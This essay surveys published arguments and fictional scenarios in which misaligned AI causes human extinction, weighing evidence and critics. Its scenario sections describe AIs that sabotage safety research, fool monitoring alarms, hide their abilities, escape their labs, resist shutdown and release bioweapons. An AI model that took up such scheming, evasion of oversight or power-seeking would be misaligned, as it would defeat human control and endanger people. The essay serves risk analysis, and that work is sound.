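# How a misaligned AI could cause human extinction: the published scenarios and their critics

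## What does the claim that AI could kill everyone mean?

Some AI researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, meaning the death of every human being. They include scientists who developed the technology and heads of companies that sell it. Other researchers find the idea implausible. Founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that people might lose control of capable machines, and this worry has revived as AI systems have improved.

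People often respond to warnings of extinction by asking how it would happen. Steinberg put this question to Google's chatbot Gemini in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, a column for the Chicago Sun-Times. The reply listed an AI with the wrong goal, an AI that people can no longer switch off, people who use AI to do harm, and a slow slide into dependence on systems that nobody understands. Steinberg responded "Again, how?" to Gemini's description of an AI that "neutralizes" whatever stands in its way. The question came up again in September 2026, when TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) covered a departure from a leading AI company. About a week later, Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, reported that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity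 within the decade.

The best-known version of the warning is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on May 30, 2023. It says that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, as it should with other dangers to society as a whole, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won computing's Turing Award, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic; Meta's leaders did not sign.

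The sentence does not describe how an AI failure would lead to extinction, or specify whether the danger comes from AI systems themselves or from people who use them. This omission fits the statement's purpose, which according to the preamble was to open up discussion and make widely known how many experts share the concern. A short sentence is also easier to sign for people who have different scenarios in mind. The Week's *How could AI cause human extinction?* nonetheless called the message vague. It also relayed two scenarios from Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, in which malicious people use AI to create biological weapons or deliberately release an AI that tries to harm humanity. Both begin with a person who means harm, so neither explains how an AI that nobody meant to be dangerous would kill everyone. The statement is good evidence that many well-informed people are worried, but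 it does not support any particular scenario.

### Misaligned AI, misuse and takeover

A misaligned AI is a system that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, February 2026) gives an example. Researchers wanted an AI to answer questions correctly, so they used people's judgments of its answers as feedback. The system got better at convincing the judges that its answers were correct, but the answers did not become more accurate. Researchers call this goal misspecification, meaning that the goal they specified only imperfectly matched the one they had in mind.

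An AI can also learn the wrong goal when the feedback is correct. In another experiment in the same report, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, but the coin was always in the same place. When they moved it, the AI ignored the coin and went to the old spot. It had learned a rule that matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in that spot. This error is called goal misgeneralisation.

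Neither failure involves hatred or consciousness. For that reason, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call "Will AI hate humanity?" the wrong question in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, their analysis of how AI failures might grow into disasters of this size. The better questions are what goal the system is pursuing, what actions it can take, and what chances people have to step in.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI as a tool, and the AI may be following its instructions perfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki treat misuse and misalignment as separate variables because they have different causes and call for different remedies. In their scheme, misuse depends mainly on what the system can do, what it has access to, how harmful the user's purpose is and how weak the safeguards are. When an AI acts on its own misaligned goal, the risk also depends on how far it can act without approval, whether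 it can keep operating and how well it plans. Making an AI more faithful to its user's wishes reduces misalignment, but it does not stop a user who wants to kill people.

Some scenarios seem to involve both misuse and misalignment, such as when an AI persuades or pays a person to do something dangerous. The classification depends on whose goal the work serves. If the person is carrying out a step in the AI's plan, the case counts as misalignment.

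Scenarios about misaligned AI usually assume a very capable system, such as a superintelligence, which is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, say its advantages might include planning, speed, memory, and skill at persuading people. The standard argument is that such a system could foresee and counter human attempts to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that ability alone is not enough, because a system also needs tools, money, permissions, or people who act on its output. A system that excels at mathematics, for example, may have little influence outside the room where people use it. They also doubt that a system must be superintelligent to be dangerous, since a narrower one in a critical position could do great damage, but they do not conclude that moderately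 capable systems could cause extinction.

An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining control of society against the will of humans. Many writers instead use the term "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, if AI disrupts enough of what people rely on to govern themselves. An argument that AI could take over doesn't by itself show that everyone would die, because people might survive even an irreversible loss of control, living in a dystopia or at the margins of a world they no longer run (*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026).

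### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that public debate tends to run together.

- Extinction: no living human remains.
- Irreversible collapse: some people survive, but humanity has permanently lost the capacity to keep or rebuild a viable civilization.
- Permanent disempowerment: people have lost all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way of getting it back. They may be numerous, healthy and rich.

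The term "existential catastrophe" covers extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Swoboda and colleagues found that people on both sides of the debate use such terms loosely. An essay by Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms, and Aidan Gomez, an AI executive who criticizes the focus on such risks, switched between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" in the same way. Swoboda and colleagues propose to read "existential risk" mainly as the risk of extinction, since most people in the AI debate are discussing that. This is simpler, but it leaves no name for outcomes in which people survive but humanity's prospects are permanently lost, and some of the more plausible AI scenarios may end that way. The wider sense is more useful, provided that writers specify which outcome they are arguing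 about.

Specifying the outcome matters because evidence for one outcome is not evidence for another. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on what could kill everyone, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite a model in which war between Russia and the United States leads to more than five billion deaths, mostly from famine after smoke blocks the sunlight. Other modelers expect less smoke and milder effects. Even on the higher estimate, billions of people would survive, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins judge that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

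To cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in all the environments where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Human efforts to understand and respond to the threat would also have to fall short. People live far apart, and some depend much less than others on power grids, trade and governments. An AI failure that wrecked the world's institutions would still need some other way to kill the people who could live without them. This is the strongest general reason for doubting any extinction scenario, and it still applies to scenarios that end with the fall of governments. However, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins add that disasters can trigger one another or happen together, and a combination might do what no single disaster could. Nuclear war, for instance, would badly weaken the world's ability to respond to anything else.

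Predicting irreversible collapse requires a different argument. Someone who predicts it has to explain what would stop the survivors from ever reorganizing. A long period of ruin does not show that the loss is permanent, because societies might stay poor and disorganized for centuries and still recover.

Humanity could be permanently disempowered without a disaster. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a sensible reason, until people no longer had the knowledge or institutions to take the decisions back. Evidence of growing dependence on AI is directly relevant to this outcome, but it is weak evidence that anyone would die. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to take them back, so anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose that power.

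### The links from failure to extinction

For outcomes that run through a disaster, Sienicki and Sienicki set out a chain. Applied to extinction, it has seven parts:

1. A hazardous process begins. An AI acts on a goal nobody intended, for example, or someone puts an AI to harmful use.
2. The process has real effects in the world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. Attempts to intervene fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilization.
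6. Efforts to preserve human life, or to recover, fail as well.
7. Nobody is left alive.

The order is illustrative. Several steps may happen at once, and the last people could die during the catastrophe instead of after a failed recovery. Disempowerment by gradual delegation follows a separate chain, in which people transfer authority to AI systems, lose influence over time, and eventually can't reverse the process.

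Each step needs its own argument because different evidence bears on it. The coin experiment concerns the first step. It shows that an AI can learn an unintended goal, but not what effects the AI would have in the real world, which depend on the tools and permissions people give it and on whether anyone acts on its output. Research on infrastructure bears on the third step. Electricity, communications, transport and finance depend on one another, and in some mathematical models of linked networks a failure in one cascades through the rest. Sienicki and Sienicki accept those models as a reason to study how AI failures might spread, but not as evidence of a route to extinction, because real networks have backups, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures that may stop a cascade.

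The fourth step is that human intervention fails. Sienicki and Sienicki grant that switching a system off is often effective, particularly when it runs on known machines. It is harder if nobody has noticed the danger, if copies are running in several places, or if a hospital or a bank cannot work without the system. A shutdown also cannot undo what has already happened. Whether intervention would fail therefore depends partly on institutions and cannot be settled by testing an AI's intelligence. The sixth step is even further from computer science, because it depends on food, disease, geography and the resilience of small communities.

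There is less evidence about the later steps toward extinction. Researchers can observe misaligned behavior in experiments, measure how quickly people detect it, and rehearse recovery from a local failure. Nobody can test the final steps, so conclusions about them rest on extrapolation.

Sienicki and Sienicki express part of this as a formula:

P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without a catastrophe)

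Q is the probability that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes, given that the catastrophe has happened. The last term accounts for gradual disempowerment. The formula comes without numbers, but invented ones show how it is useful. For extinction alone, Q becomes the chance that humanity escapes extinction after the catastrophe, and the last term is left out. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent. One thinks humanity would escape extinction in 99 out of 100 such catastrophes, and the other thinks it would in only half. The first estimates a 0.1 percent risk of extinction and the second 5 percent, which is fifty times higher, even though they agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

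The length of the chain is not enough reason to dismiss the whole argument. If each of the six transitions had an even chance, the probability of all six would be less than 2 percent, but that calculation is valid only if each figure assumes that all the earlier transitions have happened. People who estimate the steps one by one can easily forget this. The steps may also share causes. Emergency response and later recovery can rely on the same communications, power supply and officials, so whatever defeats one may defeat the other. There may also be more than one route to the same outcome, in which case blocking one lowers the total risk by less than it seems to.

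## Why would a misaligned AI kill people?

A misaligned AI might kill people because they are in the way of something it is trying to do, even if it doesn't hate them. The argument starts from instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants because they help with another goal, just as most people want money for what it buys. Saying that an AI "wants" something here means only that it reliably picks actions that bring that thing about.

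*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its standard form. Its orthogonality thesis holds that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, so a brilliant one might care only about something trivial. Its instrumental convergence thesis holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because these help with a wide range of final goals. The intermediate goals include staying in existence, protecting one's goals from change, becoming smarter, developing technology and acquiring resources. For example, an AI that only wants to prove theorems can prove more of them if it stays switched on and has more computers.

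### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) develops this idea into an argument with six premises about the world by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it.

1. Developers will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI systems that beat the best humans at work that brings power (such as science, strategy or persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people.
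2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, which Carlsmith sets at more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
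6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. Power helps with nearly any objective, so an AI with a flawed objective will usually have a reason to seek it, and an AI that plans and understands the world can recognize this. Carlsmith contrasts this with an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its goals, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. That AI is misaligned and may do real harm, but it does not threaten humanity unless it also seeks power, for example by breaking into other computers or stopping engineers from removing it.

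Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could be false. Developers will penalize power-seeking when they see it, and this might produce systems that never consider seeking power. But such a system would have to keep passing over plans it knows would work, and Carlsmith suspects this is hard to achieve.

The argument ends with people losing power. None of its six premises is about death, so anyone who predicts extinction has to add a step.

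### Which premises have evidence behind them?

The first two premises need less argument than they did in 2021, because companies now sell AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks. The third has partial support. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found strong evidence that AI systems exploit flaws in the goals their designers give them. One system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash for points instead of finishing the race. At the time, Hadshar found no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power, and some researchers she interviewed said experiments were only a small part of their reasons for concern.

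Researchers have since tested one instrumental goal directly: staying switched on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave AI models a series of questions. Partway through, they told the models that asking for the next question would run a script that shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later questions. Some leading models resisted in some situations. But for twelve of the models, most of the results might well count as evidence against widespread resistance.

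This gives premise 4 only a little support. Predicting a catastrophe from the experiment requires inferring that future systems will also resist shutdown, and that they will do so even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* treats the second inference as the doubtful one. A model that continues a quiz after a warning has hurt nobody, and the reason for stopping may not have been clear to it. Premise 5 rests on reasoning alone, and premise 6 is largely a judgment about what makes a future bad.

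Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the reasoning has a gap. Bostrom claims both that power would help with many goals and that many agents will therefore pursue it. The first claim can be true without the second, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad could use more money but cares too much about other people and the rule of law to rob a bank, even with no risk of arrest. The argument also requires an AI to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that it will pursue some power.

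Carlsmith had considered a similar objection, that many people are not very ambitious. He answers that most people are about as capable as their neighbors and that power is usually hard for them to get. Few of them try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. An AI far more capable than everyone around it might find power as easy to get as that check. However, picking up the check harms nobody, unlike robbing the bank. Whether a misaligned AI would take power at humanity's expense depends on whether its training has taught it values anything like the scruples that stop Thorstad.

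Thorstad is fairly optimistic on that question. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run trials. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would do this, and it said no on moral grounds. The reply is good evidence that language models understand what people mean by such an instruction, but weaker evidence about how a model would act if it could carry out the plan, since a system can describe the right action and then take a different one.

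Some researchers have tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that compares how many options each choice leaves open. In a simplified example, a machine can end up switched off or in one of two other states, which it can reach only while it is on. There are six ways to assign the values 1, 2 and 3 to these three states, and being off has the highest value in only two of them. If the machine could reach a hundred states while on, being off would be best in about one assignment in a hundred, so in this sense "most" goals favor staying on.

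Thorstad objects that training does not pick goals at random. There are many ways to harm an old lady at a street crossing, but their number is weak evidence about whether a given passer-by will help her. The theorem also implies that if designers replaced the off state with a large network of harmless states that the machine could never leave, such as counting sheep, most machines would go there. Either the danger has an easy fix, then, or counting states is a poor guide to behavior. Thorstad also draws on Gallow, another philosopher, who argues that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an AI with fewer agents to interact with. Even a machine that tends to keep its options open might therefore have a reason to leave people in charge of their own affairs. The theorem adds little to Carlsmith's informal case, which still depends on what training does to an AI's goals.

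### Four reasons for killing

Much of the published argument about motives comes from one online exchange. Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* explains why an AI indifferent to people would kill them, and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote a long reply. Together they cover four reasons.

A misaligned AI might kill people to stop them from resisting it. Carlsmith notes that an AI could find it useful to harm people who threatened its plans or competed with it for power. Christiano adds that a fairly weak AI might make threats and carry them out, or might have no way to ensure that people were harmless except by killing them. A very powerful AI would have less reason to kill, because it could guard against people with trivial effort.

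People might also build a rival superintelligence, since they would have just built one. Soares thinks that killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that an AI in control could assign several superintelligent guards to every living person and use only a tiny share of its resources.

Both motives explain mass killing better than they explain extinction. A remote fishing village doesn't threaten an AI the way armies and chip factories might. The lack of a motive to kill everyone matters because researchers at RAND, an American research institute, found that extinction would have to be intended. A very cautious AI might still want to make sure survivors never rebuild, but that is a weaker reason to hunt down the last of them.

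The third motive is resources. Soares quotes a line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk: "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else." Plants and animals also hold energy that an AI could burn to finish its other projects sooner. A common objection is that the rest of the universe has far more energy. Soares replies that an AI could use both, and would use up the living world as long as this yielded more energy than it took to collect. Christiano estimates that killing people would add between a billionth and a trillionth to the AI's resources, which is still enough reason for a completely indifferent AI to do it.

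An AI might also kill people without having any use for them or for anything they are made of. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if an AI uses the world's resources for its own ends and doesn't care about people, "we tend to die as a side effect." For example, it might surround the sun with solar collectors and leave the Earth to freeze. Christiano thinks it more plausible that very fast industrial growth would ruin the climate. An economy run by AI systems might have similar effects without any takeover. If the planet became uninhabitable, even people on remote islands would die, whereas a war against armies and governments might not reach them.

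Christiano thinks the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover is conflict among the AI systems. A single AI that controlled everything would lose almost nothing by delaying a few days to keep the Earth livable. But if several AIs were racing each other, one that waited those few days could lose a large share of what they were competing for.

### Would an AI in control spare people?

An AI that had just taken over might still need human workers. Carlsmith points out that the world's infrastructure suits people, and that an AI could use payment, persuasion or threats to get them to work for it. This would protect people only until machines could do the work. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around.

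An AI could also have practical reasons not to kill people. An attack might fail, and Carlsmith notes that an AI could gain much of its power peacefully by providing valuable goods and services. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, adds that an AI might want to keep human allies during a transition. These reasons also weaken once the AI's position is secure.

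Trade could benefit people who already have some other protection from a misaligned AI, but it wouldn't protect them by itself. Two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But this assumes that neither can simply take what the other has. According to *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, an AI that could make far better use of human resources would try to seize them even if it had only one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding. Greenblatt considers a stranger bargain, in which aliens that the AI expects to meet later would reward it for keeping people alive.

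The main disagreement is about whether an AI would care about people even slightly. Christiano argues that very little care would be enough for it to spare them. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on many causes, including the treatment of fictional characters and respect for gods they doubt exist. Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that an AI built by humans and in contact with them throughout its existence would lack even one preference this small in their favor.

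Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care about something resembling humans, but such an AI might replace people with a version it liked better. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same position in the *Resources for Chapter 5* on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On another page of the site, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they accept that survival is possible but call extinction "overwhelmingly more likely."

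I find Christiano's side of this more convincing on one point.

His argument requires only that one of an AI's many preferences slightly favor keeping people alive. Extinction is near-certain only if the AI has no such preference, or if none of those it has would actually lead it to protect people. But a small preference protects people only as long as protecting them takes few resources. Greenblatt lists cases in which even that would not be enough: the AI might be impatient, be racing other AIs, or never get around to something it cared about so little.

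Greenblatt roughly estimated the chance of extinction if misaligned AIs take over. He thinks there is an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. That gives about a 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that a small motive exists and is enough. After some adjustments, including for AIs that care more strongly, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills everyone at 15 percent. Violence during the takeover adds about 5 points, and an active wish to kill or alter people adds about 4, for a total of roughly 25 percent. Counting the cases where some people survive, he expects about half of all people to die on average. These are guesses from notes that Greenblatt calls low-effort, but they are why he finds near-certain extinction implausible, even though he expects a takeover to be terrible.

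One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens. The reader argued that if developers could align an AI well enough that it cared about people in the right way, it probably would not have taken over. The argument fairly challenges the 85 percent, but it assumes that alignment mostly succeeds or fails as a whole. An AI could care somewhat about people and still want power more.

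The two sides also disagree about how much the question matters. Greenblatt thinks most people should do the same things about AI whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10 percent or 90 percent, since a takeover would be a disaster either way. A participant in the exchange with Soares objected that most people care a great deal about whether they and their families will be killed. The participant compared warning of certain death without good grounds to a climate activist claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone. Soares answered that his post was only about an AI with no concern for people at all, and did not by itself show that everyone would die.

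Part of the gap comes from what each side counts as death. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI rewires their brains without their consent and makes them into someone very different, but as alive if they agree to have their minds copied onto a computer. Soares counts it as killing if an AI replaces humanity with an improved imitation, so he would call some futures extinction that another writer might call survival.

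## How do the published scenarios run from start to finish?

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a set of short stories for people who ask how AI could cause extinction. Their subject is omnicide, meaning the killing of all or almost all humans. This is slightly broader than extinction, since a few people might survive. They sort the stories by who, if anyone, intends the killing:

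- Nobody: a machine economy replaces farms with solar panels and other equipment, and most people starve.
- States: countries leave their defense to huge drone fleets with automatic rules for retaliation, and border clashes grow into a world war.
- Institutions: robotics companies end up fighting their own governments, and one company releases a biological weapon.
- Individuals: a small group that wants everyone dead plans a worldwide attack with the help of AI.
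- AI: AI systems kill people, and no human intended omnicide.

A story that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on the list. Critch and Tsimerman also count a killing as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and almost everyone died as a result. The five categories are defined so that they cover every possible case, which does not make any of them likely. The categories also don't match the division between misuse and misalignment. If a misaligned AI overheated the planet without meaning to kill anyone, the deaths would count as unintended, even though an AI with the wrong goal caused them.

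Critch and Tsimerman's story about an AI that intends to kill is about two pages long. Three longer stories by other authors describe the same kind of case. The four differ mainly in whether the AI takes control peacefully and kills people later, or kills people to take control.

### An AI that takes control before it kills

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that gradually take over the work of AI research. In October 2027 the story splits into two endings, "slowdown" and "race", and everyone dies in the race ending.

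By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system that is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human speed. Training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and reliably rewarded honesty only where someone could check the answer. As a result, its goals are roughly to keep doing AI research, keep gaining knowledge and influence, and avoid shutdown. It gives very little weight to what people want.

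OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging some of its work on AI safety, and tools that give a rough picture of its thinking suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover surprisingly often. Someone leaks a memo about this to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese company is only two months behind. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using it.

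From then on the AI gains power mostly by being useful. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to the company. Agent-5 advises members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders, who soon talk to it for hours a day. It also makes sure the committee sees reassuring evidence. The AI has not yet attacked anyone by December 2027, which is probably the last month in which people have any plausible chance of keeping control.

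In 2028 Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument about the United States in Beijing. Both countries set up special zones where AI runs the factories, and by the end of the year these produce a million robots a month. In 2029 the two sides' AIs propose a peace deal in which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. People believe it will serve all of humanity, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs. For a while life is very good, with cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, and a luxurious income for people without jobs.

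By 2030 the robot economy is running out of space. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill most people within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers and on submarines. The AI keeps scans of its victims' brains and creates humanlike creatures that sit in offices and approve of everything that happens. This ending illustrates Soares's warning that an AI with some interest in people might replace them with a version it liked better.

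The attack comes about two and a half years after people lose control, so doubts about the biological weapon hardly affect the rest of the argument. An AI that already ran the world's factories and armies would have other ways to kill people. The more important steps are the vote to keep using Agent-4 and the later decisions to give its successors authority over industry and weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues say these steps don't require extraordinary persuasion, and that the scenario would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. However, the scenario does require that the evidence against the AI stay inconclusive for months and that people have no strong defenses of their own. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, disputes the second assumption.

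### Killing as a way to gain control

In the middle part of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, an AI that kills some people to make the rest depend on it. SuperSummary's study guide to the book sets out the events in order.

A company called Galvanic tests Sable overnight on hard mathematics problems, using 200,000 processors for sixteen hours. As Sable works, its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer recognize dangerous reasoning. Sable realizes that it could achieve more if it escaped. It can't escape that night, so it solves the problems in a way that will lead Galvanic's next round of training to pass its plans on to later versions. It could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. According to a passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario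 in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, it chooses not to because a proof would attract too much attention.

Days later Galvanic releases Sable to business customers. Copies of Sable start working together, steal the model from Galvanic and run it on computers that nobody monitors. Over about the next five months they earn and steal money, befriend lonely people and gain influence over institutions. Sable's main priority is now to stop anyone from building a rival AI, so it sabotages other companies. It aims to weaken human control, but it still needs people to run the power plants and data centers.

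Sable therefore designs a disease that kills slowly and that people can treat only with the AI's help. A researcher who thinks he is making something beneficial starts the outbreak. Six months later, a tenth of the world's population is dead. The survivors rely on Sable for treatment and give it every available processor, and robots take over the jobs of the dead.

Three years after it left the laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to make itself smarter without changing its goals. It quickly becomes a superintelligence, and about a week later it has technology far beyond anything people have made and no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares think that Sable would probably kill the remaining people deliberately, but that its industry might instead kill them as a side effect by heating the planet or blocking the sun. These two endings could belong in different categories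 in Critch and Tsimerman's scheme.

In this story, the disease makes people hand over computers and jobs much faster than they otherwise would, but it doesn't cause the extinction. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that Sable doesn't kill everyone at the start because the data centers would fail without maintenance.

Alexander, though, thinks the plot has too many dramatic twists. Sable becomes dangerous within hours because of an invented technique that lets a single mind get much smarter by running on more machines. Alexander argues that this technique conveniently accounts for the gap between Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect one AI to become dangerous suddenly, and more moderate researchers, who expect many competing AIs to improve over several years. He says that if Yudkowsky and Soares think the technique is likely, they should defend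 it. He prefers the "boring" course of *AI 2027*, in which people give an AI control of the economy because it makes economic sense. AI in Context, which made a video of the Sable story, dropped the technique and used many separate copies of a more ordinary model. The retelling suggests that the plot doesn't need the technique, but it doesn't settle how suddenly an AI could become dangerous.

In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, an AI kills most of humanity while it is still gaining control, but spares the last survivors. A company called OpenEye builds an AI called U3, which starts out with an ethical personality. Its goals drift during training, and the developers don't notice because they cannot read its reasoning. By March 2026, U3 secretly controls OpenEye's data centers. It also lets foreign intelligence services obtain copies of it, and one copy gets onto the internet.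 Some rival AIs warn that U3 is misaligned, but officials dismiss the warnings because those AIs' makers would benefit if OpenEye slowed down.

Agent-5 waits for governments to hand over power, but U3's rivals are getting stronger every day, so U3 decides to bring down human society and then rebuild industry faster than they can. It uses false intelligence to start a war between the United States and China. As U3 had hoped, the war uses up much of their weaponry without turning nuclear. U3 then releases several biological weapons, which human laboratory workers helped develop, believing they were working on a cure for Alzheimer's disease. When a fifth of humanity is dead, U3 offers governments the means of survival if they surrender. Russia accepts, but the United States and China fight on and lose.

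By January 2027 only 3 percent of the world's population, roughly 250 million people, is still alive. Human recruits help U3 rebuild until robots outnumber human workers in 2031. U3 could then kill the survivors, but it still has "a grain of morality", so it builds protective domes for them and looks after them. This ending fits Christiano's argument about slight preferences, but it also shows how little such a preference might protect people, because the same AI has killed billions. In Sienicki and Sienicki's terms, the outcome is permanent disempowerment, not extinction.

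One reader objected that 3 percent of humanity could not maintain the industry the AI needs, so the AI would soon stop working. The objection is more serious for Clymer's story than for *AI 2027*, where robots already run most of the economy before the attack.

Critch and Tsimerman imagine an open war. In late 2026 companies start to sell artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the story means AI that is superhuman at all essential economic work. People distrust it, and a strong taboo stops it from doing anything that affects people who haven't consented. Narrower AI systems are much less restricted. One of them, which makes entertainment for a social media company, has acquired something like the human desire to survive because it learned by imitating people.

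This AI gets a fleet of robots from a company that wants publicity. It then bribes an employee of an AGI company, with a hint of physical threat, to copy that company's system for it. The two AIs announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Fewer than half of all people accept them as rulers, and a world war breaks out between those people and everyone else. A large part of humanity dies, and the AIs' side wins.

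The survivors lead pleasant lives while the AIs quietly build a robot economy that can run without them. Once that economy is ready, the AIs begin to use living things, including people, as fuel and building material, which is the resource motive that Soares describes. The least convincing step comes earlier, when the copied AGI agrees to take over the internet as soon as the social media AI asks it to. Critch and Tsimerman give no reason why it would.

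### Where the stories agree and conflict

| | *AI 2027*, race ending | Sable | Clymer | Critch and Tsimerman, AI story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's motive | To keep doing research and growing; people are in the way | To gain knowledge and resources, and to stop rivals | Goals that drifted in training, and fear of rivals | To survive; later, to get fuel and materials |
| How it gains power | Becomes indispensable to governments and armies | Escapes, gathers money, and makes people depend on it in a pandemic | Secretly takes over data centers, then brings down society | Takes over the internet and many robots, then wins a war |
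| What people do for it | Keep using it, build its factories, give it weapons | Release it, work for it, unknowingly start the outbreak | Unknowingly do its laboratory work, fight each other, help it rebuild | Supply robots, copy an AGI, fight on its side |
| Broad means of killing | Biological weapons, then drones | Disease, then deliberate killing or the side effects of industry | War and biological weapons | War, then the use of people as material |
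| Time taken | Nearly three years from the committee's vote | A little over three years from the overnight test | About two years from the start of the story | Not stated |
| What keeps the AI running | A robot economy | People, then robots, then its own technology | Human recruits, then robots | People, then robots |
| What happens to people | Extinction | Extinction | About 3 percent survive | Extinction |

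In all three stories that end in extinction, the last people die only after the AI can do without human workers. Until then, it needs people to keep its computers powered and repaired. Extinction by these routes therefore requires very capable robots or some other replacement for human labor, as well as a very intelligent AI. Clymer's U3 attacks before it has that replacement. In the summer of 2026, humans still outnumber robots by a million to one, so U3 needs to keep some people alive.

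This also affects the objection that some people would survive almost any disaster. None of the authors expects a single outbreak to kill everyone while people still run the world. In the scenarios that end in extinction, the AI already controls enough machines to reach the survivors, or changes the planet so much that nobody can live on it. That makes the final step easier to believe, but the argument then depends more on the earlier claim that an AI could get so much power.

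The scenarios differ most in when the AI gains control. In *AI 2027*, the AI has practically complete control before it kills anyone. Sable has hidden influence before the outbreak and uses the outbreak to turn that influence into control. The AIs in Critch and Tsimerman's story announce that they are in charge, but they have to win a war before they actually are. U3 attacks because it does not yet have control.

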